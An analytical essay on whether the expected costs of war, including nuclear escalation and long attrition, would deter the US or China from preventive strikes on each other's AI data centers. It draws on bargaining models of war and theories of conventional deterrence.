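# Preventive Strikes on a Rival's AI Compute: Do the Expected Costs of War Deter Them?

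## AI compute as a military target, and the argument that costs deter an attack

AI compute means the specialized chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house and power those chips. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and each needs a growing stock of compute to keep competing. If one of them believed it was losing, it might consider attacking its rival's compute. A common view is that no sane government would risk such an attack, because it could start a very costly war, possibly a long one between nuclear powers. That view depends on several claims about costs, gains and what leaders fear most, and some of those claims are much more certain than others.

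### What compute is and where it stands

Most advanced AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Engineers train a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, a little each time until the output improves. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, describes massing these chips in data centers as the present route to more capable AI. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put spending on compute clusters by the biggest US technology companies at some $670 billion for 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP, and worldwide spending on data centers at almost $1 trillion.

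A training run is a single computation split among many chips that must constantly exchange results. This is fastest when the chips are close together, so developers put them in a few very large sites. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College wrote for the Modern War Institute in June 2026 that a traditional data center might draw twenty megawatts or more, as much as fifteen to twenty thousand American homes. They added that training clusters can exceed 100,000 GPUs and draw about 150 megawatts, and that a single run may soon need a gigawatt. Companies plan much larger campuses, including an eleven-gigawatt site in Texas. The chips come from very few places, and Taiwan produces a large share of the advanced ones.

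Large AI data centers are costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Their transmission lines, cooling plant and sometimes their own power stations make them hard to hide. It is harder to tell what they are used for, because a hall of servers that trains one of the most capable models looks much like one that serves banks and shops. Mark Beall's *DoD & AGI Preparedness* contrasts nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, with advanced AI, which needs compute, electricity and expertise that already exist in dozens of facilities. An attacker would therefore know where the large sites were but be much less sure which of them were important to advanced AI.

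Armed forces attacked data centers in two wars in 2026. In March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones struck sites of the Russian technology company Yandex, and Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says second data centre hit by drone attack* (2026) reports that one of them housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to develop its AI model. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, sees a new front opening in war. Iran was retaliating against the United States and Israel, and Ukraine, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, was answering Russian strikes on its own data centers. Neither was trying to win an AI race. Both were also already bearing the costs of a war, so attacking one more kind of target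 added little to them, whereas a state at peace would have to accept the costs of an entire war.

### Why the first to arrive might dominate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

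People who believe AGI could lead to dominance expect it to do so by speeding up research. AI that could do the work of AI researchers would help to build a better successor, which would then help to build a better one, and the same loop might extend to the design and manufacture of chips. Writers call a runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion. A modest lead at the start of one could become a lead of many years in weapons and industry. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

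Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, separate two degrees of military advantage that might follow. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure at once, but those states' nuclear weapons would still protect them from the worst. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that protection too. They imagine sensors that reveal submarines at sea, AI that finds every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defense good enough to stop any surviving missiles. Other writers speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate the others, including nuclear-armed ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how that phrase became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and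 would arrive suddenly.

There are good reasons to doubt all this. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not give any state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, random movement, computers cut off from any network or other ways of delivering a warhead. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons at a tolerable cost, and would sometimes fail.

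Fearon may well be right, but leaders considering a strike would act on what they believed at the time. Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that even if a disarming first strike is technically infeasible, the fear that a rival is close to being able to carry one out could lead a government to attack. Even a sound argument that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI would help prevent strikes on data centers only if the governments concerned found it convincing.

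### Kinds of attack, and two ways to deter them

A state launches a preventive strike when no attack is imminent, because it expects its rival to be stronger later. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, the United States seriously considered such a strike to cripple China's nuclear program. A state launches a pre-emptive strike because it believes its enemy is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. Bombing a data center to keep a rival from reaching AGI would be preventive.

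Attackers can also choose between kinetic attacks, which use physical force such as missiles, bombs or drones, and covert ones, which include cyberattacks and sabotage by agents on the inside. A saboteur might degrade a training run so that the model turns out worse, and the owners might blame their own engineers.

Stokes urges the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and he includes strikes on Chinese data centers among the possibilities. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, makes him sound much keener on strikes than he is. In the passages the article quotes, he calls kinetic attacks the most dangerous option and suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. In response, *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper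 Global Times, points out that both countries are nuclear powers and says that the meaning of such a strike "needs no elaboration". It also calls the idea "preemptive", a common mistake for "preventive". Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage as a standing deterrent to bids for AI dominance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Deterring an attack means persuading a would-be attacker that it is not worth making. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. For example, a government might announce that it would answer the bombing of its data centers by bombing the attacker's. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to achieve its aim, for example by hardening data centers, concealing some of them, or keeping enough spare capacity elsewhere to resume training within weeks. Mueller applies both ideas to AGI and adds a gentler approach, in which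 a state reassures its rival through openness or shared technology so that the status quo looks better than attacking.

Punishment works only if the victim knows whom to punish. A missile salvo leaves little doubt about who attacked, but Mueller notes that cyberattack, sabotage or assassination might stay hidden. A credible threat can also fail. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskiy, said in October that his country always responds to strikes on its data centers "in mirror-like fashion", yet Russia had been hitting them for a month, according to Cyprus Mail.

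### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument that costs deter an attack on AI compute is this:

1. Leaders weigh the expected costs of an attack against its expected gains. (False if they strike in panic, or under pressure at home, without any such reckoning.)
2. A strike on a nuclear-armed rival's compute carries very high expected costs. (False if the attacker could stay hidden, or if the rival would sooner absorb the loss than escalate.)
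3. The strike gains only a limited delay. (False if the rival needed many years to replace what it lost.)
4. Leaders do not regard losing the AI race as worse than those costs. (False if they believe that the loser would be at the winner's mercy for good.)

Conclusion: they will not strike.

The expected cost of an attack is the sum of the costs to the attacker of each possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a strike has an 89 percent chance of costing the attacker 1 unit in sanctions and minor reprisals, a 10 percent chance of starting a conventional war that costs 50, and a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that costs 10,000. The expected cost is 0.89 + 5 + 100, or about 106 units, and nearly all of it comes from the least likely outcome. Premise 2 can therefore hold even if the rival would most probably do very little. But the premise is also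 fragile, because two advisers who disagree about whether the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent or 0.1 percent will reach very different totals, and neither has much evidence for their estimate.

The gains fit into the same arithmetic. Let C be the expected cost of the strike, L the loss that leaders associate with losing the race, and d the amount by which the strike lowers their probability of losing it. The strike pays if

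d × L > C.

Since d cannot be greater than 1, a strike is never worthwhile when L is no larger than C. So if premise 4 is true without qualification, the length of the delay makes no difference. Premise 3 matters only if leaders fear losing the race more than they fear the war. If L is ten times C, the strike has to cut their chance of losing by more than ten percentage points, and a short delay might well not achieve that. If they see defeat as the end of their country's independence and put L at a thousand times C, any cut of more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough. A short delay could also produce a large d, because a few months could decide who wins a close race.

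The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 4, the premise that people outside government know least about. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, to dismiss it as science fiction, which would keep L low. But they quote President Donald Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, and they accept that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. If they are right, premise 4 could hold for years and then fail quickly, when leaders would have very little opportunity to check whether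 their fears were justified.

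## Why a state might attack before it falls behind

The comparison of C with d × L leaves out what the rival could do to avoid a strike. A government that feared for its data centers could offer concessions, such as capping its compute or sharing its technology, and a government considering a very costly war would have good reason to accept. Political scientists therefore ask why two governments that both expect to suffer from fighting do not settle first. One answer is that a state that is falling behind cannot rely on the settlement to last.

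### Why costly wars are puzzling

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates the puzzle of why wars happen with two players who have to divide $100. If they can't agree, they can go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of taking the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting would.

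The common explanation that states fight when they expect the gains to exceed the costs is incomplete, because a deal can leave both sides better off than war. Suppose two players can fight over $100 at a cost of $20 each, and one has a 90 percent chance of winning. War is worth $70 to that player and minus $10 to the other. The weaker player could offer $75 and keep $25, and both would do better than by fighting. More generally, if a state has a probability p of winning, and war would cost it c₁ and its opponent c₂ as shares of the stake, any deal that gives the state between p − c₁ and p + c₂ is better for both sides than fighting. Higher costs widen that range, so they should make peace easier.

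Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fight. The first is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to exaggerate. If both players were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. The second is a commitment problem. Both sides know there is a deal they would both prefer to war, but one side will later have an incentive to break the deal, and nobody can make that side comply.

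### The promise a rising state cannot keep

Suppose state A is losing ground to its rival, B. B does not want a war while it is still weak, so it promises A a generous share of whatever they are competing over, now and in the future. But once B is stronger, it can demand more, and A will have to give way because its chances in a war will be so poor. Both governments can foresee this, so A may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

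A can have a reason to attack even if it never expects B to attack it. According to Fearon, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil. Even if B's leaders were entirely sincere in promising to share the benefits of AGI, A would still have to consider what they, or their successors, would do once nobody could hold them to that promise.

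B could try to solve the problem by handing over some of the sources of its future strength, or by limiting them. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensating other powers for one's own gains as an example of this. In an AI race, B might transfer chips to A or put its largest data centers under joint control. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, doubt that transfers can prevent war over the most important military technologies. A transfer large enough to offset the coming shift in power could threaten B's survival, and a smaller one would be enough only if the technology was too unimportant to cause a war anyway.

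Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same mechanism also explains some pre-emptive wars. If striking first gives a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the opponent. Powell's general condition is that war breaks out when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the total the two sides would save by not fighting.

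### The condition for attacking, worked through

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how much the cost of war matters. Two states, A and B, are dividing a stake worth 1 a year, indefinitely. Both discount the future by a factor of 0.9 a year, so next year's stake is worth 0.9 today, the following year's is worth 0.81, and the whole stream is worth 10. A would win a war with probability p1 if it fought this year and p2 if it fought in any later year. The winner takes the entire stake permanently. War also costs A a one-off amount C, where C = 1 equals one year's stake.

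War now is worth 10·p1 − C to A.

The most that B can concede this year is the entire stake, worth 1. From next year, B will concede only enough to stop A from fighting, which is what a war would then be worth to A: 10·p2 − C. If that number is negative, A has no credible threat and gets nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10·p2 − C).

The declining state, A, attacks if it expects more from war now than from not attacking. Fearon writes the condition as δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor, c is A's cost of war, and p1 and p2 are the rising state's chances of winning now and later. The two conditions give the same answers as long as A's threat to fight later is still worth something.

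Suppose A has an even chance of winning now, so p1 = 0.5. If C = 1, war now is worth 4 and peace is worth at most 0.1 + 9·p2, so A attacks if p2 is below about 0.43. A fall of seven percentage points in one year is therefore enough to start a war. Tripling the cost to C = 3 lowers the threshold only slightly, to about 0.41. But from C = 4 upward, war now is worth at most 1, and A can get that much by accepting B's best offer for this year. A then never attacks, even if it expects to have no chance of winning later.

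Moderate costs deter so little here because A still faces them if it waits. B knows that A would find a war next year just as costly, so it demands more in negotiations. A saves C by keeping the peace this year but then loses nearly as much in the bargaining.

This result depends heavily on B keeping everything that the two sides save by not fighting. Powell's model of preventive war lets the declining state make the offers instead, so that it keeps those savings. If a war would also cost B a one-off amount C, peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (10·p2 + C) to A, and costs deter much more:

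| Cost of war to each side (C) | Value to A of war now | A attacks if p2 is below: B keeps the savings | A attacks if p2 is below: A keeps the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.41 | never |
| 4 | 1 | never | never |

The last column comes from Powell's general condition. If the costs of war are below those thresholds, A attacks however the two sides would have shared the savings. If they fall between the thresholds in the third and last columns, A's decision depends on how hard a bargain it expects B to drive. A government that feared its rival would use AGI to dominate it would presumably expect a very hard bargain, so the third column is more relevant to an AI race. But moderate costs might be enough to deter a government with a less extreme view of its rival.

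The speed of the decline also matters. Suppose C = 1, B keeps the savings, and A's chance of winning will fall from 50 to 30 percent. A attacks if the drop happens within a year, but never attacks if it is spread over ten years at two points a year, because B can make up for each year's drop with a concession that same year. On this account, a slow and steady loss of ground in AI would be much less dangerous than the sudden jump that people expect from an intelligence explosion.

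### When losing is worse than getting nothing

In the example so far, the worst result of defeat for A is getting none of the stake. People who fear a decisive strategic advantage are worried about something worse, such as permanent subjugation. So let losing be worth −L rather than 0, with L measured in years of the stake. We can apply this to a case in which costs had deterred an attack, where C = 4.5, p1 = 0.5 and p2 = 0.

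Before the change, war now was worth 0.5 and peace was worth 1. With the change, peace is worth 1 − 0.9 × L, and A attacks once L exceeds about 0.56. This assumes that A escapes the extra loss even if it loses the war, perhaps because the war wrecks B's AI program whoever wins. If a victorious B would dominate A, war is worth only 0.5 − 0.5 × L, and A attacks once L exceeds 1.25. Neither threshold is large compared with the total stake of 10.

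Under the less favorable assumption for A, the condition for any C of 4 or more is

0.4 × L > C − 4.

This is nearly the same as d × L > C. The 0.4 is the difference between a certain loss a year from now, which A discounts to 0.9, and a 50 percent chance of losing today. However high the cost, A will attack if L is large enough. If C were 100, or ten times the value of the stake, A would still attack if it put L above 240. The model cannot show whether real leaders could consider defeat that bad, which depends on psychology and politics.

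A's chance of success limits this effect. With C = 4.5 and only a 20 percent chance of winning now, A attacks only if L exceeds 35. With a 10 percent chance or less, A does not attack however much it fears defeat, because attacking would barely reduce its chance of losing and would bring the loss forward by a year. Deterrence by denial can therefore work even on a government so frightened that no threat of punishment would stop it.

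### Visible and hidden build-ups

In Fearon's model, power shifts by itself, as it might when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts result from a decision to invest in military power, and that this changes the prediction. If A can see B's investment perfectly, B knows that starting a dangerous program would provoke an attack before the program paid off. This threat deters B from starting one, so A has no need to attack.

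When B can hide the investment, it may be tempted to build a weapon in secret and present A with the finished product. A knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that A would lose 10 if a secret program succeeded and 4 by fighting a preventive war that was certain to stop it. A should then attack whenever it thinks the probability of a program is above 40 percent. If A is 60 percent sure and its estimates are well calibrated, it will attack, and in four out of ten such cases there will be no program to destroy, even though A's reasoning was sound.

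Supporters of the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 justified it on preventive grounds. The Bush administration argued that Iraq was secretly rebuilding its weapons programs and that waiting for proof was too dangerous. Iraq's denials were hard to believe because it had hidden a nuclear program before 1991, and Saddam Hussein had reasons to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no militarily significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

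Uncertainty only partly explains the Iraq War. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and had found no revived nuclear program. The United States could have waited to learn more from them, but it invaded anyway. Some of its leaders wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons, and they read ambiguous intelligence in the most alarming way. A similar mix of real uncertainty and prior conviction seems quite possible in a dispute over AI.

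In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, state A knows that state B is trying to acquire a new military technology but does not know when B will succeed. Even a very large shift in power does not lead to war if it is unlikely to come soon. A would rather put off the costs of fighting, so it waits and watches B's progress.

In the worked example, suppose that a breakthrough by B would leave A with nothing, and that B concedes the entire stake each year until then. With C = 1, A does better to wait as long as the chance of a breakthrough in the coming year is below about 17 percent. With C = 3, the threshold is about 44 percent. If B's chance of success keeps rising, costs in this range delay an attack but do not prevent it. Waiting also gives B time to succeed first. If the chance of a breakthrough is 5 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third, a state with C = 1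 waits until the start of the third year to attack, and there is a roughly one-in-seven chance that B has already succeeded by then.

Bas and Coe think this may help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. US intelligence considered a Soviet atomic test most likely by 1953 and was surprised by the one in 1949. Bas and Coe accept that the material or moral costs of such a war might have been enough to prevent it anyway.

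In Bas and Coe's model, A knows that B has a program but not how far it has got, and B gains from hiding its progress. If A could follow every step, it would know when B was about to succeed and would have the strongest reason to attack then. If A can only guess, it may never feel sure enough to attack. Debs and Monteiro find that secrecy leads to war, but in their model B hides whether it has a program at all. The United States and China each know that the other is developing advanced AI, so Bas and Coe's model is probably the closer fit, though that doesn't settle how well either country could follow the other's progress.

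Uncertainty about B's progress can also make A more anxious as time passes. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) let A observe B's program imperfectly over many periods. Chance affects when the program advances and when A finds out, and can lead to surprise breakthroughs, crises and mistaken wars. In the proofs published with the article, B's program has an early stage and a final stage, and each period without news makes A think it more likely that B has reached the final one. For example, suppose that B has a 20 percent chance each year of reaching the final stage and, once there, a 25 percent chance each year of finishing. If A knows that B is at the early stage and then hears nothing, its estimate of the chance that B is in the final stage rises to 16 percent after one year and 45 percent after five. Eventually A may decide to attack without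 having learned anything new.

Bas and Coe find that better monitoring of nuclear programs, or policies that delay them, may encourage states to pursue them. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists sabotage and the ability to carry out preventive attacks among the other policies that could backfire. This may be because a government that is confident it can stop a program in time sees less need to offer a deal to end it.

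### How far the assumptions hold

All these models simplify, and some of the simplifications matter more than others for an AI race.

The basic models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell relaxes this assumption by dividing a state into two factions and supposing that victory would help the governing faction stay in power. For example, a settlement might give the state 50 out of a stake of 100. War offers an even chance of winning everything but destroys a tenth of the stake, so it is worth 45 to the state as a whole. The governing faction gets 80 percent of the state's share if it stays in power and 20 percent if it does not. If it has a 40 percent chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90 percent chance after a victory, war is worth about 33 to the faction and a settlement only 22. The faction therefore chooses war, although the state as a whole would do better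 to settle. Conversely, a leader who expected a war to end in removal from office could be more cautious than the national interest required.

Another assumption is that the two sides can divide the stake, which may not seem to fit a race in which the first to reach superintelligence gets everything. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues or take turns. Powell argues that even if only one side can have the prize, both would do better to draw lots for it, with the same odds that war would give them, than to fight over it. But the loser would have no reason to respect the draw, and in a race to AGI it could quietly go on training models. If Powell is right, the winner-take-all character of the race is dangerous mainly because nobody can enforce an agreement about it.

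The assumption that both sides know the odds is harder to defend. Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same information should agree about who would win, so any disagreement has to come from private information. But he acknowledges that real analysts can draw different conclusions from the same facts about a complicated technology. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that if uncertainty leads to war, explaining why a particular dispute became a war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This seriously limits the use of these models to predict a strike on data centers, since at best they can identify the conditions that make one more likely.

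Ignorance about a new technology may favor peace. Bas and Coe point out that most new technologies have only modest effects on the balance of power, so a government that knows little about the next one should expect little from it and have no strong reason to fight over it. War becomes more likely once people have seen what the technology can do, and they offer New Zealand's Musket Wars as an example. In the early nineteenth century, the northern Māori tribes got muskets from European ships first and attacked tribes that had none. Bas and Coe interpret these attacks as preventive, because the northern tribes could expect their rivals to get muskets soon. If Bas and Coe are right, the state most tempted to strike in an AI race might be the leader, once it had seen what its own systems could do and realized that its lead was temporary.

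The models also tend to assume that each side understands the other's aims. According to *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, uncertainty about a rising state's goals can make preventive war avoidable even when the shift in power is large. A declining state that adopts limited containment gives a hostile rival less reason to pretend to be friendly, so cooperation becomes a more believable sign of friendly aims. But learning more about a rival is not always reassuring. Powell observes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

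Scholars disagree about how often this leads to war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In a study of alliances, Benson and Smith (2021) find that allies can often limit their cooperation to avoid provoking a common enemy. They conclude that the conditions that make preventive war most attractive also make it unlikely.

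The most questionable assumption in these models, when applied to strikes on data centers, may be that the winner takes the stake permanently. A state that bombed its rival's compute would destroy buildings and chips that the rival could replace. Bas and Coe considered adding a limited attack to their 2012 model but left it out for simplicity, since they thought it would happen for the same reasons as a full war. They note that a limited attack would presumably be less destructive but that the attacker might have to repeat it. In that case, C is the cost of all the attacks and the rival's responses to them, and it has no obvious upper limit.

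A state might also attack to avoid the expense of keeping the peace. Powell considers a state that can deter its rival indefinitely, but only by spending heavily on its armed forces every year. In the worked example, spending an extra 0.3 every year forever has a present cost of 3, so a war that cost less than that and ended the need for the spending could look cheaper. President Dwight Eisenhower apparently believed that deterring the Soviet Union would work, but in 1953 he wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

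## How the prospect of a long war deters

Bargaining models such as Fearon's treat the cost of a war as a fixed amount that both governments know beforehand. In a real war, much of the cost depends on how long the fighting lasts, which nobody knows at the start. A government that would accept a week of air strikes might refuse a war of four years. The political scientist John Mearsheimer built a theory of deterrence on this difference. His *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) tries to explain why some states that consider a major non-nuclear war go ahead and others hold back.

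### Quick victories and long wars

Mearsheimer argues that whether a state attacks depends less on the balance of troops and weapons than on the strategy it believes it can carry out. In a blitzkrieg, the attacker defeats the other side quickly and completely, as Germany defeated France in 1940. In an attrition strategy, it also seeks complete victory but has to wear the enemy down slowly. In a limited-aims strategy, it seizes some territory and then switches to defense. A state will probably attack if it believes a blitzkrieg would work, but probably not if it sees a war of attrition as its only option, even if it expects to win in the end.

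Limited attacks are the easiest to carry out, but they leave the other side able to fight on. A passage in the 1983 book describes them as rarely attractive but usually not bad enough to deter a state in a crisis. In a recorded lecture, *Origins of the War In Ukraine*, Mearsheimer (2026) is more confident that states are deterred from them. He now thinks a limited attack will probably turn into a war of attrition, and that states choose one only under extreme political pressure. A raid on data centers would be a limited attack, so which view is right affects how much the prospect of a long war would deter it.

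The best evidence for the theory is what Germany did after it conquered Poland in September 1939. Hitler wanted to attack France soon afterwards, but his generals doubted that they could win and at first prevented it, as Mearsheimer (2018) recalled in an interview about *Conventional Deterrence*. Bad weather also caused several postponements. The army's plan at the time would probably have led to a stalemate. Early in 1940 it adopted a new one, an armored thrust through the Ardennes, and in May it attacked. Hitler's aims and enemy were the same, but a quick win now seemed more likely. Britain and France had meanwhile declared war on Germany without launching a major attack. They saw no quick way to win on land and hoped to win a long war through blockade.

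An attacker's belief in a quick victory can be wrong. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, its leaders expected to win within months, but the invasion became a war of attrition, which Germany lost. Mearsheimer thinks they would not have attacked if they had foreseen this.

One of Mearsheimer's Middle Eastern cases, Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973, fits less neatly. Egypt had no hope of defeating Israel outright, but President Anwar Sadat saw no other way to recover the Sinai Peninsula. Egyptian forces crossed the Suez Canal, took a strip of land and dug in. Mearsheimer groups this case with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when US economic pressure was strangling Japan and its leaders knew they could not defeat the United States decisively. He argues that in both cases political pressure was so intense that the government accepted poor military odds.

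Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel fits poorly with the claim that limited attacks become wars of attrition. The war lasted less than three weeks, and Egypt recovered the Sinai by treaty within a decade. But the United States and the Soviet Union pressed both sides to stop, and no outside power could do that in a war between the United States and China.

### How well the theory holds up

Karl Mueller (2018), in *Conventional Deterrence Redux*, describes the prospect of a quick victory with fairly small losses as close to a necessary condition for starting a war. He finds that this fits the historical record well, even outside the wars between mechanized armies that the book covers. The prospect is far from sufficient, since many states could easily defeat a neighbor but never try.

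The quantitative evidence is mixed. *Military Strategy and the Outbreak of International Conflict* covers disputes between states from 1903 to 1992. States with maneuver strategies, such as the blitzkrieg, started significantly more disputes than other states, but not more of the disputes that led to the use of force. Once in a dispute, they were significantly more likely to go to war if their opponent had an attrition strategy. This last finding supports Mearsheimer's argument, but the one about the use of force does not.

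Other critics objected to his forecast that the Soviet Union could not win quickly in Central Europe. According to Wikipedia's *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*, much of the argument was about his reliance on a rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Military Strategy Magazine faults most such analyses for neglecting NATO's actual doctrine, forces and plans. The Soviet Union never attacked, but nuclear weapons alone might explain that.

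A more basic problem is that the theory is hard to refute. If a state attacks without any plausible route to a quick victory, Mearsheimer can attribute this to unusually strong political pressure, which he offers no separate way to measure. How to classify a case is also open to dispute. On Mueller's account, Japan did believe it could win quickly. He thinks its leaders could not bear to give up their war in China, and so embraced the idea that a series of lightning attacks would demoralize the Americans and British into an armistice.

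If Mearsheimer is right about Japan, a desperate government in an AI race might attack even though it could see that a long war was likely. If Mueller is right, desperation also distorts the government's judgment of how long the war will be. In either case, the more leaders fear losing, the less the prospect of a long war deters them.

### A war of attrition as a game

Economists and biologists use a simple game to study contests of endurance. Two sides compete for a prize worth v to each, and each side loses c for every month of fighting. Either can quit at any time, and the other then takes the prize.

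Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, works out how long the two sides fight. Staying for a short extra time, dt, costs a side c·dt. If its opponent quits at a rate of λ a month, its chance of winning in that time is λ·dt. The prize is worth v, so the expected gain from staying is v·λ·dt. The side is equally willing to stay or quit when the cost equals the expected gain, which means λ = c/v. If both sides quit at this rate, the fight ends at a rate of 2c/v a month and lasts v/(2c) months on average.

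With v = 10 and c = 2, each side quits at a rate of 0.2 a month and the average fight lasts 2.5 months. Each side spends 5 on average for an even chance of a prize worth 10, so its expected gain is zero. About one fight in seven lasts more than five months, and in those fights each side spends more than the prize is worth. Continuing can still be reasonable, because quitting would not recover the money already spent.

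A side also gets zero if it gives up the prize without fighting. A declining state that expected this kind of war would gain nothing by starting it, and would do better to wait if it had any chance of keeping up peacefully. A higher monthly cost does not make the war any worse, because the war is shorter. With c = 4, the average fight lasts only 1.25 months, so each side still spends 5.

In practice, governments can rarely quit a war without some further loss. Suppose the side that quits also loses 5, perhaps because its leaders fall from power or its allies desert it. The difference between winning and quitting is then 15 instead of 10. With c = 2, the average fight lengthens to 3.75 months, and each side's expected result falls from zero to minus 5. In this version, the prospect of a long war deters mainly because the war is hard to quit.

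The game also has equilibria in which nobody fights. If one side will never quit, the other does best to yield at once, and the stubborn side takes the whole prize without fighting. An attacker who expects its victim to yield therefore expects a quick victory, much like a blitzkrieg.

An attacker will usually be unsure whether the victim will yield at once or fight a war of attrition. Suppose the attacker loses 1 by opening the fight and gains 10 if the victim yields at once, which happens with probability q. If quitting the war brings no further loss, the attacker's expected gain is 10q − 1, so it attacks if q is above 10 percent. If quitting means losing another 5, the expected gain is 10q − 5(1 − q) − 1, and it attacks only if q is above 40 percent. So even the prospect of a very damaging long war may not deter an attacker that thinks such a war is unlikely.

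When the stakes are unequal, the side that values the prize less can, oddly, be more likely to win. If the prize is worth 5 to side A and 10 to side B, and fighting costs each side 1 a month, A quits at a rate of 0.1 a month and B at a rate of 0.2. A wins two times out of three, because each side's rate of quitting has to make the other side willing to stay. Wang (2022), in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, likewise finds that the weaker player acts tougher and is more likely to win.

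Levin considers it more realistic for the weaker side to drop out immediately, and shows that a small change to the game makes this outcome more likely. If each side has a 1 percent chance of being a type that never quits, his formula implies that A yields at once 90 percent of the time in the example with stakes of 5 and 10.

The outcome may depend on how strong each side appears. In *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005), each side knows its own stake but has only a general idea of the other's. When the chance of meeting an opponent who never quits is extremely small, the side that seems to care less almost always gives up at once, even if it actually cares more.

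These results assume that both sides agree about who seems to care more, and in an AI race they might not. A state that feared permanent subjugation could easily assume that it cared more than its rival, and expect the rival to back down after a raid. The rival, having just been bombed on its own soil, could just as easily assume that it cared more. Each would then wait for the other to quit.

### From a single raid to a campaign

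A raid on a few large data centers would be as fast as a blitzkrieg but much less decisive. It might be over in a night, but it would leave the rival's government, armed forces and most of its engineers in place. It would amount to a quick victory only if the delay it caused decided the race, for example by letting the attacker reach AGI before its rival could recover.

If the rival rebuilds after a strike, the attacker has to choose between striking again and letting it catch up. Repeated strikes on rebuilt sites amount to a campaign of attrition. The attacker may use long-range missiles faster than its factories can replace them, while the defender runs down its stock of interceptors. The attacker can also lose political support at home and among allies, although the public in the country under attack might well rally behind its government. Rebuilding can be enough to draw the attacker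 into such a campaign, even if the rival never retaliates. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and were at war with Iran again within a year.

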